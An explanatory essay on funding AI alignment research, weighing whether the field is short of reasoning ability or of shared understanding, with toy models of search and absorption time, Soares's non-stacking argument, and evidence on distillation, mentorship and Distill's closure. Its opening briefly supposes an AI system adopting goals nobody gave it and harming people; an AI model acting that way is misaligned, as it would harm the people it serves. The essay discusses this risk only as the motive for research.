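# What to fund in AI alignment if the shortage is reasoning ability, and what to fund if it is shared understanding

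## The two views and what each recommends

AI alignment research studies how to build AI systems that do what people want. The worry behind it, according to Open Philanthropy's 2025 *A Call for AI Safety Research*, is that a system might adopt goals nobody gave it and hurt people while pursuing them. (Open Philanthropy, one of the field's largest funders, is now called Coefficient Giving.) Several people in the field think it moves too slowly, but they disagree about why. Some say that very few people can solve the hard problems, while others say that solutions and skills spread too slowly from the people who have them to the people who need them.

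A donor who thinks AI alignment is short of reasoning ability will fund efforts to find brilliant people, or to make people and machines more capable. One who thinks the problem is that understanding spreads poorly will instead fund writers, mentors and shared offices.

### One result and ten people who need it

*Call For Distillers* (Wentworth, 2022) describes an ordinary delay between reaching a result and explaining it. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, had been working on abstraction, the question of which few facts about a complicated system are worth keeping when one throws away the detail. The result was that two definitions of an abstraction are equivalent. One defines it as information that a system repeats in many places, and the other as information that still matters far away. The temperature of a room roughly fits both, because a thermometer in any corner will show it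 and it is most of what somebody outside needs to know about the air inside. Wentworth had the rough mathematics about two months before the post came out and spent the time between on the explanation. Wentworth still thought the explanation was poor and had yet to write up why the result was interesting.

Suppose ten other researchers need that result. Until someone worked out the mathematics, better writing could not have helped them. After that, they needed an explanation of it, and another theorist, however brilliant, would have needed the same explanation.

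A clearer explanation can save more time than it takes to write. In a hypothetical case, if a rough write-up takes ten readers 30 hours each to work through, they spend 300 hours in total. If someone spends another 60 hours improving it and each reader then needs only 10, the total falls to 160. With only two readers, the same improvement would raise the total from 60 hours to 80, so the value of a better explanation depends heavily on how many people want the result.

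*Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017), the main statement of the case for better explanation, gives the argument in general form. In a group of N researchers who all try to follow one another's work, each person spends a fixed effort *a* on explaining and an effort *b* on understanding each colleague, so the load per person is roughly *a* + *bN*. The group's total effort on understanding therefore grows with about the square of N. Past some size nobody can keep up, people retreat into specialities, and the field fragments. If people put more effort into explaining, *b* falls and the field can grow larger before it fragments.

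Search time is how long one capable researcher takes, on average, to find the next result the field needs. Absorption time is how long the next contributor takes to understand that result well enough to build on it. When each result depends on the one before, each step takes the search time plus the absorption time. If search takes 24 months and absorption takes 2, perfect explanations would save 2 months out of 26, but if the figures were reversed, they would save 24.

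The **intelligence bottleneck** is the view that search time is the main limit, because so few people or machines can solve the hard problems at all. The **transmission bottleneck** is the view that absorption time is the main limit, because results, methods and judgement pass slowly between researchers. Wentworth's two months don't fit neatly under either view, because they delayed readers and also took working time from someone who finds new results.

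### Field-building and the interventions

Field-building is work that enlarges or improves a research field without doing its research. Examples on the Center for AI Safety's *Field Building Projects* page include workshops, competitions, social events, fellowships and online resources. Benson-Tilsen (2025) makes the same distinction in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, which defines the technical problem as designing an artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) that does what humans would want. Recruiting, fundraising, governance and field-building fall outside that problem.

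Most of the interventions that follow from the transmission view are field-building. The simplest is explanatory writing, or distillation, which means rewriting existing results so that others can understand them faster. (In machine learning, the word also means training one model on another's outputs.) Apprenticeship passes on knowledge that nobody has written down. Kidd (2023) says in *Parallelizing AI alignment research* that mentors hold a good deal of knowledge that is hard to get any other way, and that working with them gives a newcomer quick, high-quality feedback. Ryan Kidd helps run MATS. *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Garg, 2026) collects and compares projects from MATS and three other programmes, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp. Placements are short. The *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) on cleverhack lists one at the AI company Anthropic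 that lasts six weeks to six months, though it takes established technical leaders rather than beginners. Programmes also recruit only once or twice a year, so an applicant can easily wait longer than the placement lasts.

Co-location means putting researchers in the same building. The Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* programme, with hubs in San Francisco and Berlin, offers office space, grants and computing power, and gives priority to applicants who will turn up in person. Tools for thought are software and shared methods that take over or organise some part of thinking, such as search engines or version control. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (Benson-Tilsen, 2024) counts them as a rather weak way of making people better at solving problems, because nobody can observe thinking well enough to share or debug it. But they belong with transmission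 here because much of their benefit comes from making other people's work easier to find, check and reuse.

People who lean towards the intelligence view have three main things to fund. One is recruitment, the only one of the three that is field-building in the usual sense. Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, wants recruits at about the level of a physics postdoc. Another is human intelligence amplification, which means raising people's problem-solving ability by biological or technical means. Benson-Tilsen puts most hope in choosing or editing the genomes of future children, but lists the time they need to grow up as a drawback.

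The third is AI assistance, in which AI does the research itself. In a talk on automating alignment, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that the problem may need a lot of labour quickly, while humans are slow and few. Carlsmith's intermediate goal is to safely automate alignment research at the level of top human experts, which would not require superintelligence. How close this is depends on the kind of work. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) separates empirical research (designing and running experiments), conceptual research (working out what to aim for and how to measure it) and direct work (making a particular system more aligned). AI agents are already close to doing much of the empirical research. Conceptual research is harder to automate because there is no reliable signal of what counts as progress.

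*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) fits that division. The study covers ten alignment failures, all measurable with public benchmarks or automated audits, and its authors warn that the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

In the table, the length of a placement comes from the Anthropic example. The other times are rough estimates.

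| View | Intervention | Mechanism | Time before it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission | Explanatory writing | A clearer account cuts the hours each reader needs | Weeks to months per piece |
| Transmission | Apprenticeship | A newcomer picks up unwritten skill and judgement by working beside a mentor | Six weeks to six months per placement, plus the wait for an intake |
| Transmission | Co-location | People ask the author directly instead of waiting for a paper | Months to set up, then weeks |
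| Transmission | Tools for thought | Software and shared methods make existing work easier to find, check and reuse | Days to adopt an existing tool, years to develop a new one |
| Intelligence | Recruiting exceptional people | People who can make headway on the hard problems start working on them | Months for someone already qualified, years for someone who must still study |
| Intelligence | Cognitive enhancement | Biological or technical means raise problem-solving ability | Two decades or more for children, unknown for adults |
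| Intelligence | AI assistance | Machines supply research labour that the human population cannot | Already useful on measurable failures, unknown for conceptual work |

How soon an intervention helps is separate from how much it helps. A good tutorial can help someone next month without making any difference to a problem nobody knows how to solve. Genome selection, if it worked, might help a great deal, but anyone who expects powerful AI within a few years would expect that help to come too late.

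### Who leans which way

The two labels are used here to sort arguments, and few authors hold either view in a pure form. The closest published wording is the title of *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026), a position paper for that year's International Conference on Machine Learning. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* contrasts intelligence with institutions, and its abstract does not mention transmission.

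Olah and Carter put the most weight on transmission, but they also say that a good explanation can take as much effort and deep understanding as the original discovery, and that a field can't leave the work to less skilled non-experts. If they are right, explanatory writing needs the same scarce people as research, and a funder can't solve a shortage of talent by paying for tutorials.

Wentworth has argued on both sides. In 2022, he called for specialists who can turn other researchers' mathematics into intuitive explanations. By 2024, he was arguing that most people entering the field lack the ability to see how to approach its core problems, and that there is no substitute for years of technical study. Both arguments can be true, since a field can be short of able people and also bad at explaining what those people find, but they favor different uses of additional funding.

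Benson-Tilsen is the clearest example of the intelligence view, and considers the technical problem so hard that amplifying human intelligence is a better investment than working on it directly. In the same text, Benson-Tilsen also complains about transmission, saying that when the few people who study the important questions share what they have learned, others do not build on it. But Benson-Tilsen also tells newcomers that they cannot get the understanding they need by reading, which would severely limit what any explanatory writing could do.

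Kidd mixes the two views most thoroughly. Kidd thinks the scarce input is research leads, people who can take responsibility for an account of the danger and a plan for dealing with it, and who are much harder to find or train than engineers. This resembles the intelligence view, but Kidd's remedy is mentorship and a cohort of peers, on the theory that a newcomer can absorb a mentor's way of thinking and then criticise it. Kidd and Wentworth's most important disagreement is probably over whether research leads are mostly born or mostly taught, which bears directly on whether to fund a training programme or a headhunter.

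Carlsmith and Cotton-Barratt write about machines, so they fit the intelligence view only loosely. But Cotton-Barratt makes one of the strongest claims for the value of added problem-solving ability, that anyone who automated conceptual research well would be approximately done with alignment.

### Other explanations for slow progress

The field's main problem may be something other than a shortage of reasoning ability or shared understanding. It might lack computing power, access to models, time, institutional capacity or people, or it might reward the wrong work.

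Experiments on large models need a lot of computing power, and some need the model's weights, the numbers set during training, which leading companies often keep private. Funders evidently take these needs seriously, since CAIS runs a computing cluster and Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The credits are weak evidence that computing power is the main limit, because a company that sells computing time would naturally give some away. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* points more clearly to limits other than talent and shared understanding. It used 28 experienced safety researchers as its human comparison, and it concedes that researchers at the leading AI companies might have developed stronger ideas because they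 may have better incentives, more resources and more time.

Time itself could be the limit. Some research has to happen in sequence, and Kidd worries that if powerful AI arrives soon, existing teams may not have time to finish. Kidd proposes running more lines of research in parallel. A separate question is whether extra people can also speed up a single line, or "stack", as Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute puts it.

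Institutional capacity covers the managers, funders and organisations that turn talent into finished work. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* disputes the assumption that alignment research will speed up in step with AI capabilities, which has led some forecasters to expect most alignment work to happen within a critical period of 6 to 12 months. The paper argues that useful automation depends on institutions that somebody has to build first. Grantmakers already seem scarce. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) guesses that there are 30 to 60 in the world and expects them to direct more than $1 billion a year soon, or roughly $17 million to $33 million each. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* puts all philanthropic spending on the field up to mid-2026 at under $5 billion. Both sources are recruiting grantmakers, so they have a reason to stress the shortage,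 but each grantmaker would still direct a large sum even if the headcount were off by half.

Poor incentives are a rival explanation to both views, and the people already discussed raise them too. Wentworth imagines two newcomers. One picks a hard problem, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and leaves it. The other picks an easy problem, produces something tangible, and keeps getting funded. If this happens across a field, most people end up on easy problems whether or not those matter. Critics of the post answer that choosing tractable problems is often good prioritisation. Braun (2026), in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, agrees with Wentworth that jobs and funding work against ambitious research, but a reply in the same thread says that ambition made research into the inner workings of AI models substantially worse. For Olah and Carter, the neglected work is explanation. They think people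 who would like to do it have no career to follow because the field doesn't count explaining as a real contribution, and they doubt that many researchers want their work to look difficult. A funder who accepts this might do more by creating permanent jobs for explainers than by commissioning individual tutorials.

The intelligence view is easy to confuse with a call for more researchers. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Woods and Ace say that alignment is a small field that is just getting started. They want thousands more people to work on it, since any one of them might be a year away from the crucial insight. Their case doesn't depend on identifying exceptional people in advance. But if Wentworth is right about the level of ability required, thousands of recruits from ordinary degree courses would make little progress on the hardest problems.

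## Finding out which bottleneck limits the field

One way to find out what limits a field is to see whether adding another able researcher helps others finish their current work sooner. If it does, a funder can speed up progress by adding people. Soares argued in 2023 that alignment researchers mostly don't speed each other up.

### Soares on stacking

By stacking, Soares means roughly that a team of highly skilled researchers four times as large would finish the job in about a quarter of the time. But Soares sees each newcomer with enough vision to open a promising direction opening a different one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two of the field's best-known theorists, run research programmes that gain nothing from each other. Wentworth's arrival didn't really speed up either of them, Adam Shimi's didn't speed up any of those three, and Vanessa Kosoy's work overlaps with none of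 the other four.

There are exceptions. Kosoy seems to have found a collaborator who thinks along similar lines, and Soares guesses that helpers and support staff could make one of these leaders about twice as fast. But Soares also tried several ways to get people who could each lead research to lead it in the same direction, and none worked.

Soares doesn't think anyone is doing anything wrong. The space of possible approaches is very wide, few people have an intuition that could guide them through it, and those few have different intuitions. He sees the same pattern in Napoleon, who never found other generals with the same spark, and in Steve Jobs, who never found a worthy successor.

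The worry is that adding people may not bring a solution much sooner. Suppose every leader's vision would eventually succeed, but only after 30 years of study along its own path. The solution then arrives 30 years after the first leader started, whether two people are working or two hundred. Soares admits that the model is crude. Real paths differ in length, so extra people do help, though perhaps not much.

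Soares's *A note about differential technological development* shows how indivisible work could matter under a deadline. Suppose alignment needs 1,000 person-years of research. Many people can do 900 of them at once, in five-year pieces. The other 100 come in four pieces that can be done at the same time, but each takes 25 years however many people are available. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. An activity that brings AGI forward by two years leaves too little time, even if it also completes all 900 person-years of divisible work. Soares's examples of indivisible work are Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry. *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work* repeats both examples in a request for ways around the problem.

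### The replies

The most direct reply is that research time is partly luck, so it shouldn't be fixed at 30 years. If each leader's time to success instead follows an exponential distribution with an average of 30 years, the chance of succeeding next month is the same however long the person has already spent. The chance that one leader is still searching after *t* years is e^(−*t*/30). The chance that *n* independent leaders are all still searching is e^(−*nt*/30), so the time to the first success is also exponential, with an average of 30/*n* years. Ten leaders would therefore wait three years on average for the first success, the same as if they had stacked perfectly.

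Computer scientists have worked out how far this goes for search programs that rely on chance. In *Prediction of Parallel Speed-ups for Las Vegas Algorithms*, Truchet, Richoux and Codognet (2012) ran many copies of a program at once and stopped when the first found a solution. Their model has a minimum time *x*₀ before any copy can succeed, followed by a random wait that averages 1/λ. One copy takes *x*₀ + 1/λ on average and *n* copies take *x*₀ + 1/(*n*λ), so the speed-up cannot exceed 1 + 1/(*x*₀λ). The model predicted real speed-ups very well up to 100 processors and to within about 20% at 256. Proportional speed-up requires *x*₀ to be zero, and *Using Sequential Runtime Distributions for the Parallel Speedup Prediction* (2024) repeats the warning that nobody has proved it for other cases.

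If 10 of Soares's 30 years are an unavoidable minimum and the other 20 are luck, ten leaders would take 12 years on average and a hundred would take 10.2. No number of leaders could be more than three times as fast as one. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much of the 30 years is luck. Wentworth insists on years of technical study, which suggests that the minimum is well above zero. It is also optimistic to assume that leaders' chances of success are independent, since people who learned the field from the same few mentors may all fail for the same reason. Kidd lists this among the reasons for running more lines of research, and wants agendas that don't tend to fail for the same reasons.

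A second group of replies is about the size of the payoff. If a few research directions are worth far more than the rest, the best of many attempts will be much better than the best of a few. One commenter simulated this with a heavy-tailed distribution and found that the expected best result grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. That is a favourable case, because growth is slower when outcomes are less extreme. For a Pareto distribution, a standard heavy-tailed curve, the expected best of *n* attempts grows roughly as *n*^(1/α), where a lower α means more extreme outcomes. Growth is nearly proportional when α is close to 1, but at α = 2, doubling the best result takes four times as many attempts. The commenter conceded that Soares is still right if every attempt needs a minimum time to pay off.

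Others replied that most directions probably won't work and that someone has to check them. If each has an independent 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one of ten works is about 40%. Trying all ten doesn't produce an answer sooner, but a funder may care more about getting an answer at all.

In a third reply, a commenter partly blames culture for alignment researchers' failure to build on earlier work. The commenter says that people in ordinary academic fields have to build on earlier work to get published, while alignment's online forums give more credit for inventing one's own formalism, which is also more fun. The commenter thinks the field could have understood agency and predictive systems several years sooner by building on the work of the neuroscientist Karl Friston, though that figure is a guess. The commenter attributes most of the problem to the nature of the subject,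 so editors and funders could expect to fix only part of it by changing the culture.

### Why non-stacking fits both views

Someone who holds the intelligence view can read Soares's observation as evidence of scarcity. On this reading, people who can open a research direction are so rare, and their intuitions so different, that two of them seldom want to pursue the same one. The remedy is a more capable person working on one of those directions.

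Someone who holds the transmission view can take the same observation as evidence that understanding another leader's programme takes so much effort (*b* in Olah and Carter's terms) that an able newcomer finds it easier to start afresh than to join in. One reply to Soares describes a weaker kind of stacking that fits this view. Early researchers had to spend time looking briefly at every obvious approach, while a later researcher can read what they found and take a more direct route, provided that they wrote it up clearly.

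Kidd distinguishes research contributors, who limit how fast a line of work can go, from research leads, who limit how many lines there can be. Soares is describing leads, so a funder who pays for engineers and assistants on an existing line could still speed it up, even if Soares is right about every leader on the list.

Yudkowsky and Christiano don't speed each other up, but we can't tell from this whether the field is short of reasoning ability or shared understanding. It would help to know whether they would speed each other up if each could understand the other's work in a week.

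### A simple model of search and absorption

The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose a solution needs *k* results, each of which depends on the one before. Let *S* be the average search time for one capable researcher, *n* the number of capable researchers who search independently, and *C* the absorption time for each result. If search times are exponential with no minimum, the first of the *n* searchers succeeds after *S*/*n* on average, and the total time is

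*T* = *k*(*S*/*n* + *C*).

If each of five results takes 24 months to find and 6 months to absorb, a single searcher needs 5 × (24 + 6) = 150 months. The table compares doubling the number of searchers with halving the absorption time.

| Searchers | Total time | With twice the searchers | With half the absorption time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 months | 90 months | 135 months |
| 4 | 60 months | 45 months | 45 months |
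| 12 | 40 months | 35 months | 25 months |
| Any number, if *S* is fixed at 24 months | 150 months | 150 months | 135 months |

With one searcher, adding another person saves far more time than improving explanations. With twelve, better explanations save more, because each search takes only 2 months and everyone then spends 6 months catching up. Doubling the number of searchers saves *kS*/2*n* months and halving absorption time saves *kC*/2, so the two save the same amount when *S*/*n* = *C*, which here happens at four searchers. The two changes may differ greatly in price, so a budget has to consider their costs as well as the months they save.

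The crossover makes *n* very important. *n* counts only the people who are looking for the particular result needed next and could find it, not everyone in the field. Even the size of the whole field is disputed. *PSA*, a recent forum post, lists only a handful of groups that work directly on aligning superintelligent AI. A commenter replied that a few hundred people do direct alignment work if research on current models is included. If a few hundred people are spread over dozens of research questions, *n* could easily be below four on the hardest questions and might be far above twelve on a popular empirical topic.

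The last row of the table is Soares's case. If every searcher needs the same fixed 24 months, they all finish together and extra people save no time. Better explanations still save 15 months. Making individual searchers faster would also save time. If helpers can double a leader's speed, as Soares guesses, *S* falls to 12 months and the total to 90. Soares's argument therefore weakens the case for recruiting more people of the same ability, but not the case for raising ability. The argument also applies to machines. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* considers cases in which limits on parallel work slow down automated research or stop it from accelerating explosively. It notes that AI researchers might partly escape these limits because each copy can become more intelligent much faster than a human can.

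The real situation is probably somewhere between the rows of the table. If 8 of the 24 months are an unavoidable minimum and the other 16 depend on luck, twelve searchers need about 77 months. Doubling the number of searchers saves only about 3 months, while halving the absorption time saves 15.

The model treats absorption time as independent of the number of searchers, though Olah and Carter would expect each person's reading to grow as more people publish. It also assumes everybody knows which result is needed next, but alignment researchers often disagree about that.

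### Tests a funder could run

The formula is useful only with rough values for *S*/*n* and *C*, and a funder can look for signs of both.

The first thing to measure is the time between a result's publication and the first work by an outsider that builds on it. A citation in an introduction doesn't count. If outsiders typically take a year to use a result that the author's colleagues were using within a month, absorption is slow, which supports the transmission view. If people pick up new results within weeks and then wait two years for the next one, search is the limit. Results that nobody reuses are hard to interpret, because they may be unimportant.

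Repeated rediscovery can mean two things, depending on the dates. When someone finds a result that another researcher published years earlier, the earlier work failed to reach them. If finding it again took less time than learning it from the original would have, that is very clear evidence for the transmission view. When several groups find the same thing within a few months, the area is crowded and more searchers would add little. Rare rediscovery suggests that researchers are spread thinly over a large space. An outsider who replied to Soares guessed that this is true of alignment, because in a crowded field even very productive researchers would routinely find that somebody had already had their ideas.

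The time newcomers take to reach current work is easier to collect, since training programmes can record when people start and when they first produce something new. If even strong entrants need several years, and that time is rising, there is too much to learn or it is badly explained. If newcomers understand the current work within months and then get stuck on the same problems as everyone else, better teaching won't help them much. Large differences in time between people with the same materials and mentors suggest differences in ability.

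The only experiment among these tests measures whether a better explanation speeds other people up. A programme could pay someone to rewrite a difficult result, then randomly give half of a new cohort the rewrite and the other half the original. It would time how long each group takes to reproduce the result and to prove or test an extension of it. If the group with the rewrite is faster at both, understanding the original was taking up significant time. If it is faster only at reproducing the result, the explanation worked but something else limits new research. A null result would be weaker evidence, because some skills pass only between people who work together, so apprenticeship might succeed where the rewrite failed.

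One person who replied to Soares suggested also studying the history of important discoveries to find out how people made them and whether extra researchers could have made them sooner. This would help to estimate the minimum search time, but famous discoveries are a biased sample because they leave out people who worked for 30 years on an approach that failed.

### Evidence from research in general

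Economists have measured some of these quantities across whole industries. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, Benjamin Jones (2008) argues that as the stock of knowledge grows, each generation must either study for longer or learn a narrower field and work in teams, because nobody is born knowing what earlier generations discovered. Jones looked for both responses in 2.1 million US patents from 1975 to 1999, and found birth dates for about 56,000 inventors by matching names and postcodes to public records.

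Average team size rose 35%, from 1.73 to 2.33 inventors per patent. Inventors' age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade. Inventors working alone became less likely to change field from one patent to the next, which Jones reads as a 6% increase in specialisation per decade. NBER's *Great Inventions Come Later in Life* reports a similar trend among Nobel laureates and great inventors, whose average age when they did their best work rose by five or six years over a century, or by about eight after allowing for nationality and field.

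This is the best general evidence that absorbing existing knowledge takes a growing share of a research career. Jones's policy lesson is that growth could depend heavily on how efficiently one generation passes its knowledge to the next. But the inventors with known ages are not a random sample, and patents are very different from alignment theory. Alignment's own literature is also young, though it builds on older work in mathematics and machine learning.

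One of Jones's results also complicates the test of how long newcomers take. Jones measured how much earlier knowledge lies behind a patent by counting the patents it cites, the patents those cite, and so on. Fields with more knowledge behind them had larger teams and more specialisation, but in nearly every field people made their first invention at about 29. Inventors seem to have coped with the extra knowledge by learning a smaller share of it. If alignment researchers do the same, the time to a first paper could stay the same while each person understands less of the others' work. A funder should therefore record how many neighbouring topics newcomers can follow, as well as how soon they publish.

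*Against the Burden of Knowledge* argues that the burden need not keep growing, because a discovery often replaces earlier work and leaves later students with less to learn. Jones also allows for this, and mentions scientific revolutions as one escape. Such a revolution would be especially welcome in alignment, where one good theory might let newcomers skip a dozen incompatible ones.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues, 2017) measures research productivity by dividing the growth rate of some useful quantity by the effective number of researchers, which is research spending divided by the wage of skilled workers. Doubling the density of computer chips every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s. Across the US economy, research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen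 by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years. Productivity also fell in more than 85% of the firms studied.

The decline isn't universal. Research productivity for cancer rose until the mid-1980s before it fell, and one of Bloom and colleagues' two measures for cotton rose over the whole period. They define a constant flow of ideas as one that produces constant percentage growth. Most of the 41-fold fall follows from that definition, because research effort rose 23-fold while growth stayed roughly level. They admit that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

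Some growth models represent how well researchers' efforts stack by raising the number of researchers to a power λ, where a value below 1 means that people duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way. With λ = 3/4, doubling the researchers produces about 1.7 times as many ideas. Bloom and colleagues find no consensus on the right value and use 1 in their main results, which show research productivity across the whole economy falling by 5.3% a year. With λ = 3/4, it still falls by 4.1% a year. Soares's toy model would put λ close to zero for alignment's leaders, far below any value Bloom and colleagues consider.

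A funder can't tell from this evidence which bottleneck is larger. Falling output per researcher could mean that the next idea takes longer to find, or that people take longer to learn enough to look for it. Bloom and colleagues treat Benjamin Jones's evidence as complementary to their own. People usually conclude that a field needs more researchers, or better ones. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* applies this reasoning to AI, arguing that if Bloom and colleagues are right, a country full of artificial geniuses is what growth requires.

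Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, dispute the premise that ideas are getting harder to find. They followed the patents of all US firms over 45 years and found that patents per unit of research input are rising. A firm's patenting is also still associated with growth in its labour productivity, about as strongly as before. The growth that patents don't account for has declined. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell instead. Patents are an imperfect count of ideas, since a firm can file more patents without having better ideas, but their steady link with productivity growth makes it less likely that they have become worthless.

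If alignment resembled the economy that Fort and colleagues describe, its researchers would be producing results at a good rate while progress on the actual problem lagged. Hiring more researchers would then mostly produce more unused results. A funder would do better to find out why people aren't using the results they already have. The results may be poorly explained, or AI companies may have little reason to adopt them.

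## Explanatory writing, textbooks and forums

If researchers ignore a result because they can't follow it, the cheapest remedy is probably a clearer write-up. Olah and Carter's *Research Debt* describes what happens when results are left poorly explained.

### What an unclear result costs

Programmers use the phrase "technical debt" for shortcuts that save time now but make software harder to work on later. Olah and Carter think research builds up something similar. An author who publishes a rough explanation saves a few weeks, but every later reader needs extra time to understand it. Some of the debt is bad writing. Some is poor notation or badly chosen concepts, which readers have to translate for as long as the field keeps using them. The rest is undigested ideas, where the author published the result without finding a simple way to understand it. Often somebody has thought of a much better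 explanation but never writes it down, because journals don't usually publish such work.

Even a tiny improvement to an explanation is worthwhile if enough people read it. By Olah and Carter's count, more than 100,000 people read Olah's average blog post, so saving each reader one second saves about 28 hours in total.

Alignment theory has far fewer readers, but an explanation can still save more time than it takes to write. Suppose a writer spends three months (13 weeks) on an explanation that saves each of 100 readers two weeks. The readers save 200 weeks in total, about 15 times what the writer spent, and the first seven readers alone save more time than the writing took. Even if the writer's time is worth five times a reader's, the explanation takes the equivalent of 65 weeks of readers' time and saves 200.

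That calculation holds only if all 100 readers needed the result and would otherwise have worked through the original. If 80 of them read the piece out of curiosity and never use it, the useful saving drops to 40 weeks, and the expensive writer's work is a net loss.

The total time an explanation saves its readers can also overstate how much it speeds up the field. In the model of search and absorption, an explanation that saves each reader two weeks brings the next result forward by two weeks at most, however many readers it has. If the writer is also the person who would have found that result, the field may wait three months to gain those two weeks. This is a good reason to pay someone other than the discoverer to write it. The explanation will mainly help people who arrive later, since anyone who needed the result when it came out will probably have worked through the original already.

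### Doing the job

Wentworth's *Call For Distillers* describes two kinds of distiller. An independent distiller explains work that other people have published. Wentworth's example is Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about alignment, though Miles aims at a wider audience. An adjunct distiller works with one researcher or a small team and regularly writes up their thinking, as Mark Xu did for Evan Hubinger and Paul Christiano. This saves the researchers time, but the distiller first has to find researchers who want the help.

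Either way, the best results to distill are those that several people need for their current work. The easiest way to find them is to ask researchers which papers they gave up trying to understand.

Understanding a result can take longer than writing about it. In *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning*, Greydanus (2020) describes the work behind an article on how AI agents learn to estimate future rewards: rereading a standard textbook, watching a lecture course, spending a lot of time at a whiteboard, and a couple of times deleting the whole draft and starting again. Wentworth thinks the scarce skills are inventing new examples and finding the intuitive story behind the mathematics. A new example also helps check understanding, because a writer who can only repeat the author's example may not have understood the idea.

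The original author should then read the draft for errors. A commenter on *How to get people to produce more great exposition* warns that writers who get the subject wrong can produce very popular but misleading explanations. The commenter also describes texts that experts all admire but beginners can't follow, so the author's approval isn't enough. The writer can ask someone from the intended audience to think aloud as they read, and note where they get stuck. Afterwards, the reader should try a problem that the text doesn't solve. An AI system can now produce a first draft in minutes, which makes these checks a larger share of the work.

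Someone also has to keep explanations up to date. Distill, the online journal that published *Research Debt*, put a public history of changes under its articles and invited readers to report mistakes. The question-and-answer site AISafety.info, which Miles started, twice paid small teams of editors for three months to improve and expand its material. When *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch* was published, the site had 280 live answers and hundreds more in draft. If each live answer needs two hours of upkeep a year, maintaining them all would take 560 hours, or about 14 weeks of full-time work.

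### What people have tried in alignment

The largest effort is the AI Alignment Forum, which the team behind the discussion site LessWrong launched in October 2018. *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (Habryka, 2018) lists making it easier for new people to start technical research, partly through better introductory material, as one of the forum's main goals. The people who run the forum estimate that a newcomer in 2017 needed 200 hours or more to understand the field from public sources, if it was possible at all, and that by 2020 reading the best posts for 20 to 30 hours was enough. That would be a very large fall in absorption time, but the figures are their own rough estimates, and they have used them to raise money.

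Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) are more critical in *Understanding AI alignment research*. They collected and analysed the field's published work, and say that researchers' habit of sharing ideas quickly across many media has made the field opaque and hard for young researchers to enter. Both accounts could be right, because a newcomer with a good reading list has a much easier time than one without. According to *Welcome & FAQ!*, the forum had about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments shortly before its third birthday. Reading the posts alone would take 500 hours at 15 minutes each.

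Alignment researchers have continued to publish quickly. OpenAI's *Hello World* introduces an alignment blog as a kind of lab notebook, for ideas too early, too narrow or too fast-moving for a full paper. Other researchers hear about the work sooner, but they have to do more to make sense of it themselves.

Curricula help by choosing and ordering the reading. AGI Safety Fundamentals, a course of set readings and group discussion, became a model for others, including a course for distillers. *Announcing the Distillation for Alignment Practicum (DAP)* (2022) describes a six-week trial in groups of three or four, with core readings, exercises and a facilitator. Textbooks such as Dan Hendrycks's *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024) can give newcomers a common vocabulary. But Olah and Carter doubt that a textbook can clear a field's research debt, because a single author has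 too little time to polish every idea from scratch.

Wentworth's call also inspired a 2022 contest, in which a student group at UC Berkeley offered prizes of up to $2,500 for explanations of alignment research. It received 48 entries from 26 universities, and the winner explained some of Wentworth's work. Two judges who worked in alignment scored each entry, which is a reasonable way to check accuracy but doesn't show well whether a beginner would learn anything. The organiser mostly valued the contest for finding promising students and, after consulting Wentworth, thought the winner was at about the right level for MATS. The contest took roughly 130 to 150 hours of people's time, which seems reasonable for a talent search.

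The wave of projects that followed the call was a disappointing source of good explanations. A later reviewer of Wentworth's post thought some of the results were great but many were "kinda meh". Many of the writers were beginners, because writing an explanation is a good way to learn a subject, and the reviewer came to flinch at the word "distillation" in a title. The reviewer also pointed out that Wentworth had asked for distillers, which contests don't automatically produce.

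*How to get people to produce more great exposition* objects to relying on calls and prizes, which make most sense if plenty of people can already explain things well and only need a push. It argues that almost nobody can do so reliably, and that people should study scientifically what makes an explanation work. Wentworth broadly agreed and conceded that the call hadn't addressed the main bottleneck, but added that great explainers should be unusually easy to identify, because anyone can see their work and even people with less expertise can judge it. If so, a funder would probably do better to pay one proven explainer for several years than to offer fifty students a prize.

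### Why Distill stopped

Distill, which ran from 2016 to 2021, tried to solve the career problem that Olah and Carter had described. Its founders hoped that researchers would get academic credit for explanations and interactive diagrams if a proper journal published them.

When Distill (2021) announced a hiatus, its editors said they no longer believed that publishing in a journal would make institutions take such articles more seriously. In their view, more liberal institutions took good articles seriously wherever they appeared, while conservative ones were not persuaded by the journal. The editors also decided that the main obstacle for authors was the huge effort and unusual combination of scientific and design skill the articles required, rather than the lack of a place to publish.

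Much of that effort came from the editors, who were volunteers with other jobs. They often spent 50 hours or more improving the diagrams and prose of early articles. They had to coach authors they might later reject, and their advice often came too late to change the foundations of an article. Sometimes an editor contributed enough to deserve co-authorship, which then looked like a conflict of interest. Several editors burned out. They concluded that most authors should publish on their own websites, and the hiatus is now indefinite.

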